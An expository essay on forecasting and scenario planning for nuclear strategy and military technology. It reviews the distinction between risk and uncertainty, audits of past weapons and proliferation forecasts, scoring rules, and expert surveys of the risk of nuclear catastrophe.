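# Scenario planning and forecasting under deep uncertainty for military technology and nuclear strategy

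## Deciding about nuclear forces when the future cannot be predicted

Scenario planning and forecasting are methods for thinking about the future in order to make better decisions. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, which planners write to test their plans, not to predict. Companies, public agencies and armed forces use both.

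Scenario planning and forecasting are hardest to apply in a few areas, and one of them is nuclear strategy, which covers what nuclear weapons are for, how many a country needs, and when its leaders might use them. Governments decide these questions decades ahead, with almost no experience of nuclear war to draw on and no agreed way to judge how new technology, especially artificial intelligence, will affect nuclear strategy.

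### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His chapter on the *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty* explains why the distinction matters in business. A merchant who knows the probability of every outcome still cannot tell how a single venture will end, but over many ventures the losses become a fixed cost that he can add to his prices. Insurance works the same way, so it needs known odds and many repetitions.

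Stein (2024), in *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, applies the distinction to international security. Leaders face risk when they have reliable data from many repeated cases. They face uncertainty when they can list the possible outcomes but have no such data. For example, an analyst asked by a president for the probability of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in the next decade could honestly say only that he did not know. Under what Stein calls radical uncertainty, leaders cannot even list the outcomes. She quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937, two years before war broke out in Europe, that nobody could calculate a probability for a European war or for the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know."

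Policy analysts use a broader concept, deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

Experts in the American nuclear debate disagree about facts, probabilities and values all at once. Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, sorts them into four schools. Believers in dominance hold that nuclear weapons did not change the nature of war, so the United States must be able to defeat an enemy at every level of violence. Advocates of flexible response want forces that can survive an attack, and some of them also want lower-yield weapons, because an enemy may not believe that Washington would answer a small strike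 with an all-out one. Advocates of minimum deterrence think a few survivable weapons are enough and that "more usable" ones make accidents and miscalculation more likely. Abolitionists consider the peace that deterrence provides precarious at best, and the weapons immoral in any case. One expert told Scoblic that deterrence theory had not changed in 70 years.

Lempert and colleagues ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across many possible futures, rather than trying to predict which one will occur. Analysts call the resulting policies robust.

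### Why nuclear strategy is an extreme case

Scoblic notes that the historian Francis Gavin has reduced the basic evidence to three numbers: two atomic bombs used, both by the United States in August 1945; nine states with nuclear weapons; and zero nuclear wars.

More than one explanation fits the absence of nuclear war since 1945, and Gavin (2019) sets out the main ones in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*. Most realists and many American strategists credit deterrence, arguing that leaders knew no political goal was worth a nuclear war. Others credit luck, and point to crises and accidents that nearly led to one. Still others think the weapons had little to do with it, since conquest was no longer worthwhile once land ceased to be the main source of power. The choice matters for policy because disarmament is dangerous if deterrence kept the peace, whereas keeping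 the arsenals is dangerous if luck did. Gavin calls the hypotheses "largely unprovable". He observes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, even though that war did happen and they have millions of pages of documents about it.

Statistics offer limited help. Three political scientists used data sets of 52 and 210 cases to study whether nuclear superiority or nuclear threats win crises. Gavin (2014), in *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, objected that such data sets include confrontations over places like Haiti and El Salvador, where nuclear weapons may have played no part, and omit crises that deterrence prevented. He was also more concerned with the rare crisis that ends in catastrophe than with the average one.

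Secrecy further limits the historical record. In 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a strategy of "flexible response", which called for more conventional forces in Europe and more nuclear options than a single massive strike. Scholars assumed that his speeches described the actual policy. Gavin found in the archives that Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson were willing, and at times seemed eager, to bring American troops home from Europe, and that McNamara was among the leading advocates of steep withdrawals throughout the 1960s. A decade later, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and his team examined the war plan and were stunned to find the rigid, massive strike that everyone thought Kennedy had discarded.

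Forecasts about nuclear weapons can affect the outcomes they predict, because governments read them and act on them. After China tested an atomic device in October 1964, most US policymakers regretted the spread of nuclear weapons but thought they could do little about it. President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's former deputy, to consider what a world of many nuclear states would be like. The committee urged every measure short of preventive attack to avoid such a world, and Johnson shifted policy accordingly. In Gavin's account, this shift prepared the ground for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The gloomy forecasts of the early 1960s did not come true, but that may be partly because they alarmed governments into acting.

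Opponents adapt over days as well as decades. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy had almost two weeks to learn and to deal with Moscow. Gavin suggests that if Kennedy had been forced to decide on 16 October, he might well have chosen something quite different from the settlement of 27 and 28 October, which few would have proposed at the start.

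Yet governments have to buy weapons for the long run. "Every policy is a prediction," Scoblic writes, and the United States is now building the arsenal that its policymakers think the country will need decades from now. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) puts the planned spending at $1.3 trillion over a few decades. The Trident D-5, a submarine missile that American engineers developed during the Cold War, is still at sea. Egeland, Fraise and Taha write that the purchases and arms control decisions now before several nuclear-armed states will shape international security for decades.

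### Nuclear terms and the path to a launch

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. It usually relies on submarines, because an attacker cannot easily find them. Many Cold War academics held that a state with second-strike forces gained nothing by building more, but US governments did not act as if they agreed. Even while signing arms control treaties in the 1970s, they invested in more accurate missiles and in tracking Soviet submarines. According to research cited in *Rethinking the Bomb*, Soviet leaders came to doubt that they could keep a secure second strike indefinitely.

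Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first or race for more arms. Gavin warns that strategists have understood the term in widely different ways and that the superpowers did not consistently seek stability.

Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to protect its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It places greater demands on an arsenal than self-defence does. Russia has to believe that an American president would risk nuclear war for Estonia, and Gavin links this credibility problem to the large US arsenal and to Washington's willingness to use nuclear weapons first. Escalation is an increase in a war's violence or scope, and strategists most fear the step from conventional to nuclear fighting.

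Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry orders. In broad outline, the US sequence begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. Some minutes later, ground radars pick up the missiles. Duty officers compare the readings and judge whether the attack is real. If they think it may be, senior commanders brief the president in an emergency conference and describe the options in the war plan. Only the president can order a launch. He proves his identity with a code, the military transmits the order, and crews authenticate it before they fire. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States and one from a submarine offshore takes far less, so the president may have ten minutes or less to choose. He may lose the land-based missiles in their silos if he waits,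 but launching immediately could start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

American forces usually open a conventional war by trying to disable the enemy's command and communications. In *We Need to Talk*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Gavin relays the worry that a nuclear-armed enemy could mistake this for an attempt to disarm it and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

### Forecasts, scenarios, counterfactuals and wargames

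Forecasters estimate how probable an event is. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in 2023 was consistently below 0.5 percent. Scenario writers describe a plausible future and examine how present plans would fare in it. Scoblic, following the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, brought experts together to write accounts of nuclear dangers in 2043, without assigning them probabilities.

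Historians use counterfactuals to ask what would have happened had some condition been different. Gavin, for example, thinks there could not have been a Cuban missile crisis in a world without nuclear weapons. Organisers use wargames to study what people do when an opponent pushes back, so players make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences.

Only the forecast has a date on which anyone can check it. All these methods are limited because, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him.

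### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20 percent chance, about one in five of them happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that when political experts called an event certain, it happened only 80 percent of the time.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 20 percent to an event that does not happen scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the event does happen, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50 percent always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Over many questions, a forecaster does best by stating the probability he believes.

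Scoring forecasts against outcomes is almost no help in judging forecasts of nuclear war. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) mentions the statistician Nate Silver's assumption that the chance of a large-scale nuclear war is around 0.35 percent a year. After a year without war, a forecaster who had said 0.35 percent would have a squared error of about 0.00001, and one who had said 1 percent would have a squared error of 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, though the second forecaster thinks the danger is almost three times as great. Eighty years without such a war do not show which forecaster is right either. If the yearly chance were constant, the probability of eighty years without war would be about 76 percent at 0.35 percent a year, 45 percent at 1 percent, and 20 percent at 2 percent.

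### The case against probabilities

Peter Katzenstein, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the problem is more than a shortage of data. In the introduction to his book, *"An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth" Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, he argues that risk and uncertainty always occur together in world politics and that scholars keep trying, without success, to convert uncertainty into risk. He uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, in which people can calculate, and large worlds, in which they cannot. Scholars treat the large world as a small one, either by extrapolating from statistical regularities or by assuming that leaders are rational, and are then shocked by what happens. For example, Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, bet around 1980 that the Soviet Union would last another century.

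Katzenstein tests this on the Cuban missile crisis, in which neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy behaved as a calculating leader, or one made irrational by stress, would have. The United States had a 17 to 1 advantage in nuclear weapons, so a calculating Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba, and a calculating Kennedy would have run larger risks to remove them. Leaders made irrational by stress would have launched a first strike. On Katzenstein's reading, uncertainty itself changed both men's behaviour, and each came to fear an accidental war more than he feared the other side.

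Katzenstein also criticizes the use of subjective probabilities, the numbers people attach to their own beliefs when they have no frequencies to count. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that one could calculate with them as with any other probabilities, but Stein writes that he cautioned that real decision-makers were different. She thinks his followers forgot this caution. Her example is the meeting before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The CIA team leader was 95 percent sure that bin Laden was there, most others said about 80 percent, and some went as low as 30 or 40 percent. President Obama called it a coin flip and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Stein adds that the advisers had confused the probability that bin Laden was there with their confidence in that estimate.

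The argument is weaker against careful forecasting than against confident theory. Waltz's bet was a flat prediction, a habit that measuring calibration exposes. Tetlock could show that experts were overconfident only because they had given numerical probabilities. Obama's coin flip was also a probability, and because his advisers' estimates ranged from 30 to 95 percent, he could see how far they disagreed, which he could not have done if they had all said "probably." Katzenstein would keep the concept of risk, since he holds that analysts need both risk and uncertainty.

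His objection is strongest where forecasters never learn whether they were right. A forecaster who estimates whether a country will test a nuclear weapon by next December will find out and can adjust. Someone who puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.35 percent is stating a belief that may go uncorrected for decades.

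## How past forecasts of weapons and nuclear danger turned out

Many long-range forecasts from the Cold War and the 1990s have now reached their target dates, and several researchers have checked their accuracy. They examined forecasts of new weapons, the spread of nuclear arms and the risk of a nuclear attack.

### Military technology

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, is the most systematic audit. Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and a novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these works, for example that armies would use robotic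 ground vehicles as scouts.

Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts independently, skipping those outside their fields. A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a working system, put one on sale or fielded one, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects. Statements on sensing scored 0.95 and those on cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, while statements on weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. An earlier audit by the researcher Richard Albright found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent were right in computing and communications, and fewer than half were right in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to computing's steady gains and falling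 costs, which were already visible in 1967.

The 0.76 partly reflects generous rules. Another research team found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded, but that team required the event to happen close to the predicted year, while Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. They also removed caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction, and dropped statements too vague to judge. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and purely naval or air systems, so their result does not cover missile submarines, on which second-strike capability largely depends. They also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them. They consider such misses at least as serious as false predictions, because a miss could expose a country to a catastrophic surprise.

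O'Hanlon's book supplied more of the 81 statements than any other source, and he has also audited it himself. He wrote it to challenge the popular idea that the world was entering a military revolution. According to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded in the early 1990s that such a revolution was probably beginning, and the department's leaders soon agreed. Enthusiasts pointed to the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months and argued that rockets, vehicles and biotechnology were beginning to improve at a similar pace. O'Hanlon used basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with weapons scientists to rate how far each of 29 technologies would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant at most a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 percent,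 and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do things they could not previously attempt.

In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) kept 19 of his 29 earlier ratings of technological progress and revised ten. Computer hardware and software, the only two technologies he had rated revolutionary, kept that rating. He had been wrong about all eight he rated "high", since seven of them, including chemical sensors and laser communications, had made only moderate progress and robotics had made revolutionary progress. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high.

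A forecaster who had answered "moderate" all 29 times would have matched the 2018 grades in 24 cases, five more than O'Hanlon did, but would have missed the changes in computers and drones, which were the largest. Counting correct forecasts is therefore a poor way to judge a set of forecasts when a few large changes matter more than many small ones.

O'Hanlon traces his main errors to combinations of technologies and to the way armed forces responded to them. Drones improved because small computers, sensors and other parts improved together, and because the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the US military urgent reasons to use them. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable armed forces would become by relying on computers. He thinks this may be the most consequential development of the period, yet none of his 29 categories covered it. The omission matters for nuclear strategy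 because nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also runs on computers and networks.

O'Hanlon's forecast about submarines was more accurate. In the 1990s some enthusiasts claimed that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. O'Hanlon replied that light and radio waves penetrate at most 100 to 200 metres of water and that sonar was already a mature technology. In 2018 he still saw little change in sonar. O'Hanlon (2022) thinks innovation may now speed up, including in artificial intelligence, partly because China and Russia can afford to compete.

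Military thinkers had also overestimated revolutions before the 1990s. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, recalls that after the use of poison gas in the First World War, many people expected chemical weapons to transform warfare and deterrence. Gas proved less practical than conventional explosives and easier to defend against. Johnson's more recent example is network-centric warfare, which was meant to give US forces a decisive advantage by linking sensors, commanders and weapons through computer networks. Many military thinkers around 2000 expected it to transform warfare, but it did not. Johnson picked these cases because the predictions failed, so they cannot show how often forecasters exaggerate. O'Hanlon, by contrast, underestimated robotics.

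### Soviet missiles and the number of nuclear states

American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong in both directions within a decade. In the late 1950s, US intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the resulting "missile gap". By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the analysts put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Their earlier estimates were based on what Soviet factories could build, which was far more than Nikita Khrushchev chose to build. When the Soviet Union began deploying missiles in large numbers in the mid-1960s, the Pentagon's forecasts were mostly too low, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. Many officials had assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for a smaller force than the American one. Lowering later estimates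 to correct for the first error would have made the second one worse.

Kennedy made his best-known forecast, about the spread of nuclear weapons, in March 1963, when four states had them. He told reporters that there might be ten nuclear states by 1970, "unless we are successful", and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 only China and Israel had joined the four, and India had tested a device without building an arsenal. Today there are nine nuclear states. Later writers often leave out Kennedy's condition. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites the forecast as a projection of "25 or more". Kennedy's full statement was a warning about what would happen if policy failed, and the Johnson administration's turn towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the kind of success he had hoped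 for.

Experts were still making similar forecasts four decades later. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, surveyed 85 specialists for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), among them former defense secretaries, a former CIA director and a former head of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The median respondent expected two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Since then only North Korea could count as new. It first tested a device in 2006 but had already announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, only three expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

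### The Lugar survey's forecast of a nuclear attack

Lugar also asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world within ten years. The 79 people who answered gave an average of 29.2 percent and a median of 20 percent. No such attack took place, so the average has a Brier score of 0.292², or about 0.085, and the median has one of 0.04. Both are better than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have scored, but a 3 percent forecast would have scored 0.0009.

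That gap rests on one event, so it is not decisive. A decade without an attack had a 71 percent chance if the true risk of an attack was 29 percent, and a 97 percent chance if it was 3 percent. The quiet decade is therefore evidence for the lower figure by a ratio of 97 to 71, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who found the two figures equally credible in 2005 should have given the lower one only a 58 percent probability by 2015. If the risk were 29 percent in every decade, the chance of having had no attack would fall below 5 percent only after about nine decades.

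Four respondents had put the chance at 100 percent, and the single outcome is enough to show they were wrong. Their answers also raised the average, which would have been about 25 percent without them.

The survey's other forecasts also count somewhat against the respondents, though less than it might seem. On average, they saw a 33 percent chance of a major biological attack by terrorists within ten years and a 31 percent chance of a chemical one. They put the chance of a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material, affecting a large part of a city at 40 percent. Terrorists carried out no biological or radiological attack on that scale. But the four dangers were related, since much of the concern came from fear of al-Qaeda, and Lugar put the combined risk at no more than 70 percent. That left at least a 30 percent chance that none of the four would happen.

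Commentators misread the survey's estimates. A 2005 news post by the Bellona Foundation, a Norwegian environmental group, had a title that gave the 70 percent risk of any of the four kinds of attack as the risk of nuclear terrorism (listed in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's 2024 catalogue of publications that used the survey). According to a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to be valid. That does not follow, because the median respondent had put the five-year risk of a nuclear attack at 10 percent, and so thought it 90 percent likely that there would be none.

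### Expert Political Judgment

Philip Tetlock began to study expert forecasts because of the nuclear debate of the 1980s. As Scoblic recounts, doves were convinced that Ronald Reagan's arms build-up would bring nuclear war, and hawks were certain that only the build-up would prevent it. No war came, and neither side had to change its mind. Tetlock then collected forecasts on questions whose answers would be known sooner, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

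The project ran for almost 20 years and gathered 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, describes the usual format. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or strengthening it, and the expert divided ten points among them. A newspaper review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that about 27 percent of "sure things" failed to happen, somewhat more than the 20 percent implied by Scoblic's figure. About 15 percent of events with "little or no chance" did happen. On either figure for "sure things", a government that treated these experts' certainty as fact would have been wrong at least one time in five.

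The experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates but only slightly better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance. They were no more accurate inside their own fields than outside them. Their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's contrast between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes were better calibrated, and when events surprised them, they shifted their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. Scoblic thinks nuclear strategy is full of hedgehogs, which would mean that many of its experts are the kind who change their minds least when they are proved wrong.

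### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Most of Tetlock's questions covered five years or less, but he also asked a few people about the next 25 years, and by 2022 those answers could be scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used replies from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose slow-changing matters to give forecasters a fair chance.

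They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the base rate, the share of cases that did in fact change, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
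| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than the other forecasters did. For the countries that later tested a nuclear weapon, they had given an average 25-year probability of 72 percent, against 52 percent from the others, and they also gave lower probabilities in cases where proliferation did not occur. The specialists overestimated proliferation less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger that makes their field important. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

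In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues discuss explanations from two commentators on the study. Daniel Treisman suggested that proliferation has fairly regular causes that a specialist can learn, whereas each border dispute has its own. Etel Solingen thought the other forecasters had assumed, as many theorists did, that any insecure state able to build a bomb would eventually build one. Those forecasters did give higher probabilities than the specialists to most of the eight non-nuclear states that would be risks under that theory, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The exceptions were Germany and Iran. Specialists also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military force.

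How a question is asked may also matter. The specialists' average 25-year probabilities for all the candidate countries add up to about 3.8 new nuclear powers, and the other forecasters' add up to about 4.0. The actual number was three: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Lugar's respondents, who gave one total without naming countries, were much further off. The groups and dates differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a forecaster who has to name the next six nuclear states may run out of plausible candidates before reaching six.

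The evidence is still thin. The specialists' success depends on three countries, and Tetlock and colleagues say it took no genius to see that Pakistan was a likelier candidate than Ireland. There were only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of all answers were zero.

The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists had given Iran a 52 percent chance of becoming a nuclear power, so a nuclear-armed Iran would have slightly increased their lead. If the weapons had then spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared.

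The proliferation specialists' lead over the other forecasters on nuclear war depended on the outcome. In 1997 the forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists averaged 5 percent for the next ten years and 11 percent for 25, while the others averaged 13 and 18 percent. No one used a weapon, so the specialists scored better. Had there been a nuclear war before 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters who thought deterrence fragile also lost points because they gave higher probabilities of a war that did not happen. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk in those 25 years was 5 percent, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

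They recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic score instead, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a nuclear war occurs, a forecaster who had said 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.90, and one who had said 1 percent gets nearly the same score, 0.98. Their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6. The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters heavily for dismissing a disaster that happens, but like the Brier score, it can only be applied to the history that took place.

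### Why audits are difficult

Many past forecasts are worded too vaguely to check. Kott and Perconti had to discard predictions such as a "growing role of information", and they excluded a well-known 1992 assessment of the coming military revolution because it gave no date. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, notes that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the facts are secret or unrecorded, a common problem with nuclear weapons.

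Even careful questions can be ambiguous. Lugar's question on chemical weapons concerned terrorist attacks, but he summarized the results using the phrase "some type of WMD attack", meaning weapons of mass destruction. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army. The attack fulfilled the 70 percent forecast as worded in the summary, but not the forecast of a chemical attack as worded in the question.

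People also remember old forecasts selectively, quoting striking successes and ridiculous failures and forgetting the rest. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions of life fifty years later, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had counted his hits and misses. The political scientist Paul Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), credits Tetlock and colleagues with avoiding such cherry-picking, since they scored every answer to questions fixed in advance. Kott and Perconti searched the literature systematically, but they could judge only forecasts specific enough to pass their filter, and specific forecasters may be better informed than vague ones.

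Warnings are harder to assess, because a good one may prevent what it predicts. Lugar co-founded the Nunn-Lugar programme, which had paid to dismantle thousands of former Soviet warheads and helped remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. He published the survey partly to win support for more such work, and 79 percent of his respondents said their governments were spending too little on it. If those efforts reduced the danger after 2005, the experts' estimate of 29 percent may have been fair when they made it but too high for the decade that followed. Testing this would require estimating what would have happened without the programme.

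Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating conditions, as Kennedy did. A forecaster might give one probability of a nuclear-armed Iran if sanctions continue and another if they end. Only the forecast whose condition comes about can then be scored.

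## Expert probabilities and forecasting tournaments

Governments already act on estimated probabilities of nuclear use. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that President Vladimir Putin was 50 percent likely to order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops at Kherson. That fear apparently led Washington to start a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. It also made the Biden administration more reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise in the probability from 5 to 15 percent was extremely serious. These examples come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study of whether forecasting can help prevent nuclear war. Nobody can score the 50 percent forecast, because the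 Russian troops withdrew before they were encircled.

### How researchers elicit probabilities

Forecasters need a resolvable question, one worded precisely enough for everyone to agree later on whether the event happened. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, which they defined as incidents involving nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

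Even "nuclear use" is hard to define. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, counted any detonation outside a state's own territory, which treated a Russian test above the Arctic Kara Sea the same as a strike on Kyiv. They thought a narrower definition would be worse, because a state could call an explosion high above international waters a test even if it damaged the electronics of enemy ships nearby. Time limits also affect estimates. The Carnegie team set none beyond the length of the crisis. Nuclear experts generally expected a war to unfold quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their estimates. Most of the expert forecasters expected events to unfold more slowly and said such a limit would have lowered their estimates.

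Researchers often collect estimates in rounds. In three one-day workshops in 2024, the Carnegie team had participants write down probabilities alone, then discuss how the crisis might develop without sharing their numbers, to avoid biasing one another. Participants could revise their answers until they handed them in. The organisers then showed the group its results and asked why people disagreed. The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, gives feedback earlier by showing participants an anonymous summary of the group's answers before they answer again.

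Researchers then have to combine the answers, and many use the median, the middle answer when they are ranked. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 50 percent. The median is 1 percent, but the 50 percent answer raises the mean to almost 11 percent, so the choice of method can change the reported estimate tenfold.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of some event by 2030, the probability of nuclear catastrophe if it happens, and the probability of catastrophe if it does not. These answers have to be consistent with the overall risk of catastrophe. For example, the median expert put that risk at 5 percent and the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would multiply the risk by about 2.3, to 11.5 percent. Someone with those beliefs would have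 to put the risk without an invasion at about 2.8 percent, since 0.25 × 11.5 + 0.75 × 2.8 comes to 5. The researchers dropped fewer than 5 percent of the forecasts for incoherence, but 50 of the 151 participants had given at least one incoherent forecast.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead policymakers about cause and effect. A forecaster who learns that the United States and Russia will sign an arms control treaty may lower their estimate of the risk because the treaty would limit weapons, or because its signing would show that relations had already improved. Only the limit on weapons is an effect of the treaty. Williams and colleagues therefore told participants to count only what each policy itself would cause.

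### Two calculations with yearly risks

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding it for 20 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82. The risk over 20 years is therefore about 18 percent, and over a century it is 63 percent. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that with any constant yearly risk above zero, the cumulative risk eventually approaches certainty. If governments cut the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, the 20-year risk would fall to about 9.5 percent.

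No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, and this record can set an upper limit on the yearly risk. If the risk were a constant p, the probability of 81 years without nuclear use in war would be (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.6 percent. At the conventional 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only a constant yearly risk above roughly 3.6 percent.

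This limit is very loose. The long peace is statistically compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from almost zero to 3.6 percent, and a yearly risk of 3.6 percent would mean a 52 percent chance of nuclear use in the next 20 years. The risk has surely not been constant, since October 1962 was more dangerous than most months. Scouras adds that it is misleading to speak of how often nuclear attacks occur, because the first would change the likelihood of the next.

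### The study of nuclear risk to 2045

Williams and colleagues carried out the largest survey of experts on nuclear danger for the Open Nuclear Network and the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that Tetlock works with. Between March and August 2024, they surveyed 110 experts, 41 superforecasters (people who had been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments on world events) and 401 members of the public. The experts had at least five years of relevant work experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the questions.

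The median expert put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 percent, the median superforecaster at 1 percent and the median member of the public at 10 percent. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 18.5 percent or more and another quarter giving 1 percent or less. People with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates cited deterrence and the absence of nuclear use since 1945, and some argued that 10 million deaths would require an extensive exchange aimed at major cities.

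In the conditional questions, both groups estimated that fighting between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe, though experts put the chance of such fighting by 2030 at only 5 percent and superforecasters at 1.8 percent. An accidental nuclear explosion left the median forecast unchanged because participants disagreed about its effect. About half of the experts thought it would raise the risk, while roughly 15 percent of participants thought it would reduce the risk by shocking governments into action.

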